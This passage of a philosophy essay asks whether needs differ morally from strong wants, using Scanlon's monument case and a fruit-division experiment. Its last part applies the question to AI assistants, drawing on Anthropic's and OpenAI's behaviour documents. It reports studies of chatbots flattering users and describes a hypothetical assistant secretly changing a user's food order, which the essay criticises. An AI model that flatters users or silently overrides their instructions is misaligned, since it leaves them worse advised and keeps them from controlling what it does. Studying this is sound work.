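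In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) therefore concentrates on things that are good in themselves. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable abroad and doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. Zhuang asks whether David's ideal self would want him to go. If only the ideal David can tell, Zhuang thinks the theory is circular, since what is good for David then depends on what David thinks is good for him. If we can tell because David already loves music, then his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. And if David would love music only once fully informed, it is unclear why the festival is good for the actual David, who feels nothing when he hears music.

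The charge of circularity is weak, because David may in fact be disposed to enjoy music even if only he could discover this. The difficulty about the David who feels nothing is more serious, because it is hard to see what he gains from satisfying the tastes of someone he has not become. This difficulty does not arise for Lonnie's need for water, since clear fluids will restore his body whatever he feels about them, and Zhuang treats health as good for him in itself. The ideal adviser's wants seem to add least in cases like this.

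We can also ask why the adviser wants Lonnie to have clear fluids. If she has no reason, her preference is arbitrary, and it is hard to see why it would make the fluids good for him. If she wants them for him because his organs will otherwise be damaged, she already treats that damage as bad for him before she forms the preference. A defender can reply that she merely notices the damage, and that it becomes bad only because she wants to prevent it. This is consistent, but it implies that kidney failure would do Lonnie no harm if her attitude to it were different. It is easier to believe that she would then be a bad adviser.

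Some harms do depend on preferences. If the diabetic man fails to finish his marathon, his disappointment may be a real harm, but he is disappointed only because he wanted to finish.

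## Whether a need has a claim on others that an equally strong want lacks

The diabetic man may want to finish his marathon as badly as another man wants insulin. If needing a thing is only wanting it very much, the two men have equally strong claims on anyone who could help them. The second man cannot strengthen his claim by saying he needs the insulin, because the runner's want would also count as a need. So if one of two equally strong wants still has the better claim, needing a thing is not just wanting it very much. Such a case would also count against ranking claims by preference alone. *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* explains that treating two preferences on a par means letting only their strength decide which to fulfil.

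The collection *Preferences* presents two opposing views on this question side by side. In one passage John Rawls writes that wants, "however intense, are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice". In the other, the writer suggests, by way of a question, that any demand of any creature, however slight, ought to be satisfied for its own sake. One can take a position between them by accepting that a want gives other people some reason to help but denying that the reason always grows with the strength of the want.

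### The monument

The best-known case against measuring claims by the strength of a want comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*. A man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon argues that this willingness does not make the man's claim on others for help with the monument as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat.

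The man is willing to go hungry to build the monument, so he wants it at least as much as he wants proper food. If the strength of a want settled the matter, his claim to stone for it would be at least as good as his claim to food. To most people it seems weaker, even if the stone and the food would cost a donor the same. They can still accept that he has some claim to help with a project that means so much to him.

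Suppose two strangers ask us for the same £300, one to buy stone for a monument and the other to feed himself until his wages start. Neither can get the money elsewhere, and each would put up with the same hardships to get it. Most of us would help the hungry man first, as Frankfurt's principle of precedence implies. But it is hard to be sure that two people's wants are equally strong, so Scanlon's version, in which one man ranks his own wants, is a better test.

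Scanlon calls a standard for comparing what happens to different people subjective if it relies only on their preferences, and objective otherwise. He thinks that subjective standards give badly counterintuitive results about which claims are urgent, and that we seem to use objective ones. Yet he grants that our reasons for doing so look inconclusive and possibly circular. The reasoning could become circular if we say that the man has a stronger claim to food because food is more urgent, and then explain that urgency by saying that people have a stronger claim to food.

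A defender of preferences can agree that the claim to food is stronger and explain this without mentioning needs. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *four quotes on preference utilitarianism* suggests that any preference utilitarian might reach this verdict for "indirect or contingent reasons". These could include the fact that a man with a pile of stone and nothing to eat will soon have many other frustrated wants. His neighbours may also strongly prefer not to pay for his religion. Helping the hungry first is also a good rule of thumb, because a donor can check whether a man is underfed but not how devout he is. A rule that rewarded intense wants would also encourage people to exaggerate theirs.

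These reasons probably explain part of the verdict, but I doubt they explain all of it. Suppose the donor knows that the man is sincere, that nobody else will ever hear of the gift, and that the man has taken his future hunger into account and still prefers the stone. His claim to food still seems stronger than his claim to the stone. The defender can answer that we formed our reactions in ordinary life, where the rule of thumb is a good one, and can't switch them off for an imaginary case. That may be true, but the same objection applies to nearly any judgement about an imaginary case, including those that favour preferences.

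Sometimes the person with the want agrees that it gives him no strong claim. *Medical need and health need* recounts an example from Norman Daniels and James Sabin. An unhappily married man finds psychotherapy helpful and wishes his insurance would pay for it. But he accepts that he isn't ill, and he thinks it would be unfair for his insurance to cover it. His view makes sense even if he wants the therapy more than some others on his plan want treatment for their illnesses.

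### Dividing fruit by need and by taste

Other people might not share philosophers' reactions to the monument. In *On dividing justly* (1984), the economist Menahem Yaari and the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel put a related problem to a wider group. They asked respondents to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards.

In the version about needs, doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of vitamin F from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Both men want the fruit only for the vitamin, and the more of it they get, the better. In the version about tastes, the two men are in the same income-tax bracket. Jones detests avocados but likes grapefruit enough to pay up to $1.00 a pound, while Smith likes both equally and will pay up to $0.50 a pound for either.

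The figures are the same in both versions, so any rule that uses only the figures must divide the fruit the same way in both. Each respondent saw only one version. Most were applicants to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980, generally aged 18 to 23, who had five minutes to answer the question at the end of their entrance examination. They could pick one of five divisions or write in another. Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave other groups a harder case, in which Smith gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit, or will pay only $0.20 a pound.

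In the table, Smith receives the remaining grapefruit and all the avocados, except in the last row. A dash means the list did not include that division.

| Grapefruit for Jones | Needs, Smith at 50 (163 people) | Tastes, Smith at 50 (122 people) | Needs, Smith at 20 (146 people) | Tastes, Smith at 20 (102 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 35% | 3% | 47% |
| 9 | 8% | 24% | – | – |
| 8 | 82% | 28% | 7% | 28% |
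| 6 | 0% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| 4 | – | – | 82% | 6% |
| 6, with 6 avocados | 8% | 9% | 4% | 12% |

Eight grapefruit give Jones 800 milligrams of the vitamin, and Smith's 16 pieces of fruit give him the same amount. In the first group, 82% chose this equal division. The most popular answer about tastes gave Jones every grapefruit, which produces the largest total but divides it unequally, with 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith.

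The gap is wider in the harder case. When Smith's body absorbs less of the vitamin, 82% of respondents give him extra fruit until the men are equal again, at 400 milligrams each. Only 6% do so when he likes fruit less.

Minogue complained that the word "need" makes a want sound more important than it is. That effect cannot explain the distinction respondents drew here, because none of these four questions contains the word.

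The experiment still doesn't quite test whether needs outrank equally strong wants. Respondents weighed one man's vitamins against another's, or one man's enjoyment against another's, but never vitamins against enjoyment. The story also doesn't mention a shortage of vitamin F in either man's diet, so on Wiggins's definition perhaps neither of them needs the fruit. And what a person will pay is a doubtful measure of how much he wants something, even among people with similar incomes. The results do show that people divide goods by a different rule when health is at stake. A defender of preferences has to explain why people equalise in that case but mostly don't when the good at stake is enjoyment.

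However, many people reject equality when it takes far more from one person than it gives the other. In a third version about needs, Smith gets only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, so equality requires Jones to keep just two grapefruit. Compared with keeping eight, this gives Jones 600 milligrams less and Smith about 55 more. Only 38% of 52 respondents chose the equal division, though no other answer was more popular.

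In another version, Jones needs the vitamin in grapefruit, and he needs a little of a second vitamin, found in avocados, to absorb it. Smith needs only the second vitamin. Of 110 respondents, 37% chose a division that let each man use 800 milligrams of the vitamin he needed, and 38% chose one that gave Jones 1,200 and Smith 600. So the respondents did not all follow a single rule even when both men had needs.

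### Later experiments and what opinions can prove

In *Needs-Based Justice*, the political theorist David Miller reviews later experiments, most of which suggest that people give needs special weight but not absolute priority. In a 2007 study by Matania and Yaniv, participants allocated educational resources differently for a subject that every student needs, such as mathematics, than for an optional one, such as theatre. Konow found in 2001 that people would accept some unmet needs in return for large gains in efficiency.

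In Scott and Bornstein's 2009 experiment, participants let recipients' unequal contributions to a task affect even how they shared out medicine. As a result, some medicine went to people who had no use for it while others went without. Participants gave need more weight when the same goods were scarce because of a flood.

A 2017 study by Weiß, Bauer and Traub bears more directly on how people think about needs. People's ratings of how just a household's situation was jumped when the household reached the full amount it needed for a decent life, say 1,000 units of living space. One would expect the step from 600 to 800 units to matter more than the step from 800 to 1,000, since extra room helps most when a family is most cramped. Miller finds the jump puzzling and can't see how to defend it.

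Whether or not it is defensible, it suggests that people think a need can be met in full. Wants for space don't usually stop at a particular figure. But the experimenters supplied the figure, which may have led respondents to put the jump there.

Findings like these are good evidence about what "need" means. If speakers regularly treat needs differently from strong wants, the word does not mean "want very much". But the findings cannot show that the difference matters morally. Most people could be wrong about justice, as they have been before, and a critic can accept every percentage in the table and still say that respondents should have treated the two versions alike.

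Miller thinks philosophers should pay attention to popular opinion anyway. A theory of justice is supposed to guide people, so they must be able to reach it from what they already believe. Philosophers' intuitions may also be unrepresentative. In American figures that Miller cites from 1999, 80% of philosophers but only 18% of the public called themselves liberal. He adds that philosophers tend to adjust their supposedly untheoretical judgements to fit their theories. These seem good reasons to check philosophers' intuitions against surveys, though the majority view could still be wrong.

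Researchers must also check that respondents are answering the intended question. Yaari and Bar-Hillel worried that applicants taking an examination might look for a correct solution rather than consult their sense of justice. They were reassured when lecture audiences, who had no examination to pass, gave similar answers.

### Many small gains against one vital need

Public decisions often set one person's need against the wants of thousands. Wiggins objected to the London motorways partly because the planners added up small savings of time until they outweighed the loss of people's homes. He proposed a rule against this, the Limitation Principle. Roughly, if public action sacrifices one person's greater vital need to the lesser needs or mere desires of others, however many there are, it is to that extent unjust. Something else might still occasionally justify the sacrifice.

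Suppose a council pays for a night carer, without whom a man on a ventilator would die, and is considering spending the money on a firework display instead. Let the man's preference for staying alive count as 10,000 units and each spectator's preference for seeing the fireworks as 0.2 units.

| Spectators | Their total gain | The man's loss | What adding up recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | Keep the carer |
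| 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Either |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | Hold the display |

Raising the value of the man's life does not solve the problem. If he loses V and each spectator gains g, the total gain exceeds his loss once there are more than V/g spectators. Multiplying V by ten raises the break-even point from 50,000 spectators to 500,000, and a televised display could easily draw more than that. Miller finds the same fault in a principle that gives extra weight to the worst off, since enough people with minor headaches could still outweigh one person's kidney transplant. Roger Crisp, who defends such a principle, first excludes needs below a certain threshold, but admits that the key question is where to set that threshold.

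A defender of preferences need not add them up. She could compare people one at a time and help whoever has the strongest preference at stake. The man wants to live far more than any single spectator wants to see fireworks, so she would keep the carer without appealing to needs. The example therefore counts against summing preferences but not against reducing needs to them. Scanlon's case is a better test of that reduction, because if the man who wants stone and the man who wants food want them equally badly, she has to rank their claims equally even when she compares people one at a time.

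The Limitation Principle also seems to imply that, if death is worse than blindness, saving one life is more important than saving the sight of a million people, which few would accept. Steuwer's *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* discusses a compromise called limited aggregation, on which numbers matter when the harms are similar but not when one is grave and the other very minor. On this view, the sight of a million people could outweigh a life, but no number of firework displays could.

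The compromise has trouble with harms of intermediate severity. If enough cases of blindness outweigh a death, and enough lost hands outweigh a case of blindness, it is hard to say why the series should stop before it reaches headaches. Steuwer notes that critics consider the objections to limited aggregation decisive, and he responds with a new version of the view.

One person's vital needs could also be ruinously expensive. MacIntosh, in *The Mutual Limitation of Needs as Bases of Moral Entitlements*, discusses David Braybrooke's worry that keeping people alive with medical technology might use up the resources for every other need. MacIntosh suggests that people's legitimate needs limit what each of them is entitled to, and that needing a machine to stay alive is the same sort of need as needing materials for a project. The first suggestion is plausible without the second. A council that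 closed its schools and clinics to pay for one ventilator would leave other vital needs unmet, so we can refuse to do this without treating the monument as equal in importance to food.

*Justice and Needs* raises a more basic objection, that Wiggins's argument from rights fails to show that justice requires us to meet people's needs at all. But the Limitation Principle is a weaker requirement. Someone could think the council never had a duty to hire the carer and still object to its dismissing her to pay for fireworks.

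### The scholars who prefer a library

Griffin describes a group of scholars who need exercise equipment but would rather have a library extension. The example seems to show that needs do not take priority over wants. As Miller explains, Griffin thinks the library would do more for the scholars' welfare. If welfare is what matters, meeting a need is just one way to contribute to it, and satisfying a well-informed desire can contribute more.

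Like the scholars, the monument builder prefers a project to something he needs, but the two cases appear to support opposite conclusions. Scanlon says that the builder has a stronger claim to help with food than with his project, while Griffin denies that anyone must provide what the scholars need but value less.

The conflict disappears if we separate how strong a person's claim is from what form the help should take. *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* similarly proposes that even if a person does not control how much weight her concerns receive, she should control which of them receive it. On this view, the scholars may take the library instead of the equipment, but they can't demand a larger grant on the grounds that they love books so much.

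Suppose a foundation can fund either a library for scholars or equipment that a hospital ward needs to help stroke patients walk again, but not both. Even if the scholars want the library as badly as the patients want to walk, the patients have the stronger claim. The scholars' right to rank books above their own health doesn't entitle them to rank books above the patients' health.

Disagreement among the scholars has a similar effect. If nine want the library and the tenth needs the equipment for a heart condition, the nine are deciding for her as well as for themselves. Griffin's verdict was convincing because everyone who would go without the equipment had agreed to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his example as part of the case against paternalism. The example is a good argument against officials who override people's choices about their own lives, but it gives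 them no reason to treat one person's need and another person's want as equal.

It is less clear that a person's own choice always comes first. The scholars' need is not very serious, and they could presumably meet it by going for a run. If they needed insulin and asked for books instead, a donor would surely hesitate. She might doubt that they understood the danger, or she might think that such a serious need matters even when the person would rather have something else, and our reactions to the example are consistent with either explanation.

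Letting people choose the form of help also creates a problem, because the builder could accept £300 for food, spend it on stone for his monument, and come back hungry a month later with as strong a claim as before. Other people would then be paying for his monument as if it were food. They could give him meals instead, but that would override his choice. Or they could treat his later claims as weaker because he is responsible for his hunger. Miller reports that people tend to favour those who are not to blame for their needs, especially when there is too little to go round. But the builder would still need to eat, however he had spent last month's money.

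## Whether an AI assistant that serves needs serves anything beyond wants

A donor who gives the monument builder meals instead of the money he asked for has decided that serving the man's needs is different from doing what he wants. Companies that make AI assistants, which answer requests in ordinary language and increasingly carry out tasks, face a similar decision. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both said that their models should address people's needs. This could mean at least four things, and three of them involve only what people want and what it takes to get it.

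### Four ways to serve a user's needs

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a plan to lose 12 kilos in the three weeks before her sister's wedding. Losing weight that fast is dangerous, but she doesn't know it.

On the *request* reading, serving her needs means doing what she asks, so the assistant writes the plan. The word "needs" adds only a more respectful tone here.

On the *goal* reading, the assistant supplies whatever her own goal requires. If she wants to fit into a dress that is too tight, she doesn't need the plan, because a dressmaker could let out the seams. The assistant can correct her about this because whether the dress can be let out doesn't depend on what she wants. But it takes her goal as given. If her goal were to weigh 12 kilos less by the wedding, a dressmaker couldn't help, and the assistant would have to write the plan.

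On the *informed* reading, the assistant serves the preferences she would have if she knew the relevant facts, instead of her present ones. She may not know that very rapid weight loss can cause gallstones and, in extreme cases, disturb heart rhythm. Most people who learned this would choose a slower plan or a different dress, so the assistant explains the risks and offers to help with either.

On the *protective* reading, the assistant tries to protect the user from serious harm, regardless of what she wants or would want. If she asks for a dangerous plan, it declines to write it, explains why and offers safer help.

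The informed and protective readings lead to much the same answer for this woman, but to different answers for a wrestler who asks for the same plan to get under the weight limit for the last final of his career. He has read the medical evidence, is thinking clearly, and would rather risk his health than miss the match.

| Reading | The woman who doesn't know the risks | The wrestler who accepts them |
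|---|---|---|
| Request | Write the plan | Write the plan |
| Goal | Suggest letting out the dress | Write a plan that gets him under the limit and able to wrestle |
| Informed | Explain the risks and offer a slower plan | Write the plan, since he wants it with full knowledge |
| Protective | Decline, explain and offer safer help | Decline, explain and offer safer help |

Only the protective reading requires an absolute need. It assumes that the wrestler needs enough food to stay well even though he has knowingly put something else first. The goal and informed readings add facts about means and consequences, but they serve only ends that the user has or would have.

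If harm is only the frustration of informed preferences, even the protective reading adds nothing to serving wants, because the wrestler gets what he most prefers. But he would gladly reach the final without starving himself, so he, like the scholars who chose the library, seems to be accepting a harm.

The protective reading also combines a claim about what the wrestler needs with a policy for when he disagrees, and a person can accept the claim without the policy. A coach could truthfully tell him that he needs to eat more and then help him lose the weight under medical supervision because the decision is his.

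Someone with an eating disorder is a harder case for the informed reading. She may know all the medical facts and still want the plan. A defender of the reading can answer that she isn't reasoning well. But if she is fully informed, makes no mistake in logic and still wants the plan, calling her desire a symptom most naturally rests on a judgement that it harms her.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they aim at

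*Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to find the response that "correctly weighs and addresses the needs of those it is helping". They then list what Claude should pay attention to, and the list is compatible with all four readings.

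A user's "immediate desires" are what he is asking for, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. His "final goals" are the aims behind the request. For example, if a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out any others it finds, since he presumably wants the whole program to work. The informed reading appears in Askell and Carlsmith's discussion of dependence, where they accept the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as when someone wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn how to write it.

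The list also includes wellbeing, which they explain as "the long-term flourishing of the user". Whether this goes beyond wants depends on what flourishing is, and they don't adopt a theory of it. They suggest drawing on what people have learned about being good for one another, such as that flattery and isolation do damage and that honesty and support for a person's growth show care. This is close to the unanalysed list of goods that Shaw finds behind ordinary talk of needs. It fits the protective reading best, although a critic could say that it merely records what most people want when they think about it.

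Askell and Carlsmith's treatment of consent is clearer evidence. When they explain how to weigh a possible harm, they mention how severe and reversible it is, how vulnerable the people involved are, and whether a user has consented to a risk that falls only on himself. If people were harmed only by not getting what they want now, full consent would leave no harm to weigh. But they treat consent as one consideration among several, so they seem to think that people can be harmed by what they ask for.

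Anthropic says Claude should respect choices within a person's own purview "even if this potentially means harming themselves or their interests". If someone chooses a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can express concern but should accept the decision. Anthropic therefore appears to accept the claim behind the protective reading for competent adults, but to reject, at least as a general rule, overriding their choices to protect them. That doesn't settle how much Claude should help the wrestler, since respecting a decision is different from assisting with it.

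Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults "capable of determining what is good for them". This phrase could support either side of the older dispute about needs, because "determining" can mean finding out or choosing. If people find out what is good for them, they can be wrong about it and may need things they reject. If they choose it, nothing is good for them unless they have chosen it.

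One aim in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, was for models to be "aligned with the needs of users and developers". The developers are largely businesses that build products on these models, and what a business needs depends on its goals, so the goal reading fits this line best. But OpenAI also aimed to prevent its models from causing "serious harm to users or others", and it stated no exception for users who want to take the risk. This aim is protective, though it covers only harm that the models cause.

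OpenAI published a substantially reorganised version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models must understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret their specific instructions. The new version is built around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI explains as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). What matters to a person is presumably what she cares about, so this too is about her own ends.

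Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on the difference between present and considered wants. OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which it thinks risks paternalism. The model should consider how a user might respond to information he lacks or to more time to think. For example, it might ask a man whether he will regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he will decide as a decision he has already made.

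A related rule concerns what a model infers from earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions of the same or higher authority. OpenAI thus uses informed preferences to decide what the model should bring up, and actual preferences to decide what happens next. The model would tell the woman about the gallstones and perhaps the dressmaker. If she still asked for the plan, only the rules on harm could keep the model from giving it to her. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) describes most of the rules as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where they are needed to protect people.

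It is hard to tell whether the wrestler falls within those limits. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have answers that are too easy, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. Both companies also admit that their models don't yet fully behave as these documents describe.

### When people approve of answers that don't help them

Developers train assistants partly on people's reactions to their answers. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model flattered users, and confirmed in a statement about the update that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. If people give high ratings to answers that are bad for them, such training will make the assistant worse at meeting their needs on any reading of "needs" except perhaps the one that equates needs with requests. Researchers call the resulting behaviour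 sycophancy: agreeing with users or praising them whether or not they deserve it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments on how sycophantic answers affect people who consult a chatbot about a conflict with someone else. These answers made participants surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants' ratings of the answers and their trust in the model nevertheless showed a clear preference for "unconditional validation". A friendly tone had a modest effect on how participants saw the model but did not change how they judged the conflict, so the harm seems to have come from the agreement rather than the warmth.

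Sycophancy is common on some subjects. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a 2026 study by Anthropic of people who ask Claude for personal guidance, which found it in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These figures measure how Claude answered, not how the users' lives went afterwards, so we can't tell from them how often an answer that could have pleased users without helping them actually did so.

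This evidence counts against measuring a person's needs, or even wants, by the ratings he gives. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his brother, and it assures him that his brother is entirely to blame. He gives the answer a thumbs-up and doesn't call his brother for a year. If he wanted to stay close to his brother all along, the answer failed on the goal reading because it frustrated his own aim, even though he approved of it. We can explain this failure without mentioning any need beyond his wants.

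If he had no such aim at the time, the informed reading may still explain the failure, provided he would have wanted to make up once he understood his own part in the quarrel. If he would have been content to lose his brother even then, it is doubtful that the experiment's measure shows any harm to him. Willingness to repair a relationship also benefits the other person, and the brother may lose the most. In that case, the gap is between what a user approves of and what someone else needs.

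A better experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could show participants which answers had flattered them and what happened to people who followed such advice, then ask which kind of answer they wanted next time. If most participants changed their minds, the gap would be between their present and considered wants. If some still chose flattery and then lost their friends, the result would fit the view that they have a need beyond their wants, but it would not prove it. A defender of preferences could reply that losing friends does not harm people who don't miss them.

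OpenAI's proposed remedy in 2025 was to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". This should help the man who regrets losing touch with his brother. It would do little for a lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening, gradually stops expecting company and reports high satisfaction year after year. His wants have adapted, as those of the tired farmer's wife did. If he needs friends anyway, even a long-term measure of satisfaction won't show it. In a case like his, Askell and Carlsmith would have Claude support the person who relies on it emotionally while showing that it matters for him to have other sources of support.

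### The case against preferences as the target

In AI research, alignment is the project of making a system act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the common view that aligning a system with one person means making it satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible, and that aligning it with many people means doing the same for their combined preferences. Supporters of this view admit that people's preferences change, that some are antisocial, that there is no uncontroversial way to combine them, and that they are hard to infer from behaviour.

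The paper argues that nobody can fully solve these problems while treating preferences as basic in any of three ways. Treating them as *ontologically* basic means, roughly, assuming that nothing lies behind them. Yet the woman presumably prefers to be thinner for some reason, such as a belief about what the wedding guests will think of her. Treating preferences as *epistemologically* basic means assuming that we can learn what matters to people by finding out what they prefer. Treating them as *normatively* basic means assuming that satisfying them is what ultimately counts. The paper instead proposes aligning a system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate.

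Such standards could include needs. We expect a pharmacist to refuse some requests, and we don't think she does her job better the more of her customers' preferences she satisfies. But her standards might exist because customers, on reflection, want pharmacists who sometimes refuse. So an argument that preferences aren't basic leaves room for absolute needs but doesn't show that there are any.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds an objection that applies especially to the informed reading. People have preferences at several levels, from a craving this evening to a plan for the next decade, and it is unclear which level should have authority. They also form some of them while talking to the assistant. A standard that only requires satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects a user's agency from one that steers the user by shaping what they want.

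For instance, the woman could rate an assistant highly whether it found her a dressmaker or persuaded her over several weeks that she never cared about the dress. Asking what she would want if fully informed doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the assistant is also the one informing her. It could begin with the gallstones or with photographs of people who lost weight quickly. Both selections might be accurate, but her considered preference could depend on which she saw first.

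An assistant can satisfy a preference by changing the world or by changing the preference, but no conversation will reduce the amount of water a person needs. The absolute needs that Wiggins calls entrenched and Thomson calls inescapable would therefore be harder for a system to manipulate than preferences. This advantage is smaller for social needs. Someone's upbringing can give her a need for company at meals, and years with an attentive chatbot might produce a need for that chatbot. On Frankfurt's view, such a need would have real force once the person could no longer give up the desire behind it. On Thomson's view, a person who would be better off without the desire needs to be rid of it. A company that makes money from the chatbot has an interest in classifying the need as Frankfurt does.

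### Flew's question for a company

Flew feared that a politics of needs would favour people who claim to know what others need, and a similar worry applies to the companies that write these documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) accepts a version of this worry, saying that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That statement concerns society's good, not the individual user's, but the same reasoning applies, because a company that trained its models to decide what each user needs would be making that judgement for all of them.

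The worry is more serious for an AI assistant than for the council and its vegetable vouchers, because the assistant reaches more people. Askell and Carlsmith note that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. If a company has a mistaken idea of a healthy diet or marriage, its assistant may repeat the mistake in millions of conversations, and users won't hear a different view unless they consult another source.

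But an assistant that declines a request usually has less power than an official. The woman can look for a plan elsewhere, and nobody makes her eat anything. Refusing to write the plan is more like a cook refusing to serve spoiled fish than like giving a command.

This is less true when the assistant acts for people. Suppose the woman has put it in charge of her weekly food order and tells it to buy half as much as usual. It could place the order, object and ask her to confirm, or quietly buy the usual amount because she needs it. The last option is very close to what Flew feared, even if the assistant is right about her health. Both companies' documents count against it. OpenAI objects to models that decide *privately* what somebody wants, and Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to give people a watered-down version of what they asked for without telling them. An open refusal leaves her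 free to argue or to do the shopping herself.

Flew's preferred alternative also relies on the company's judgement, because somebody still has to predict what the woman would want, as an official would for the pensioner. Even on the request reading, the company must decide what the assistant should do when a request is vague and which risks it should mention unasked. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone cannot settle such questions, because being "helpful and safe" involves judgements about value.

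Companies could share these judgements with the people they affect, as Braybrooke wanted communities to do with their lists of needs. OpenAI tried something like this by having participants rank four possible answers to each of a set of invented prompts. A model called the Model Spec Ranker then ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Spec, so the company could compare the two rankings to see where its principles differ from what people prefer. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training used data about human preferences, which probably influences its rankings. If so, some of the agreement between the public and the Spec may come from the model's training rather than the Spec.

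Participants in the exercise also said which answers they preferred, but the experiments on sycophancy are a reason to treat those preferences with caution. People judging invented prompts have less reason to enjoy flattery, since it isn't about them, but they also have less at stake. A participant who has never had an eating disorder might well prefer the answer that just supplies the plan. To find out what users with an eating disorder need, a company would have to ask people who have recovered from one, along with their doctors, and then decide what to do when they disagree with the majority.

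A company's interests are a further reason for suspicion. On Flew's account, one person's needs can't rest on somebody else's wants, so people don't need to spend longer with an assistant just because the company that makes it would profit. OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. That commitment rules out the worst abuse, but somebody still has to judge when time on the site does the user good, and the user's willingness to spend it there is poor evidence that it does.
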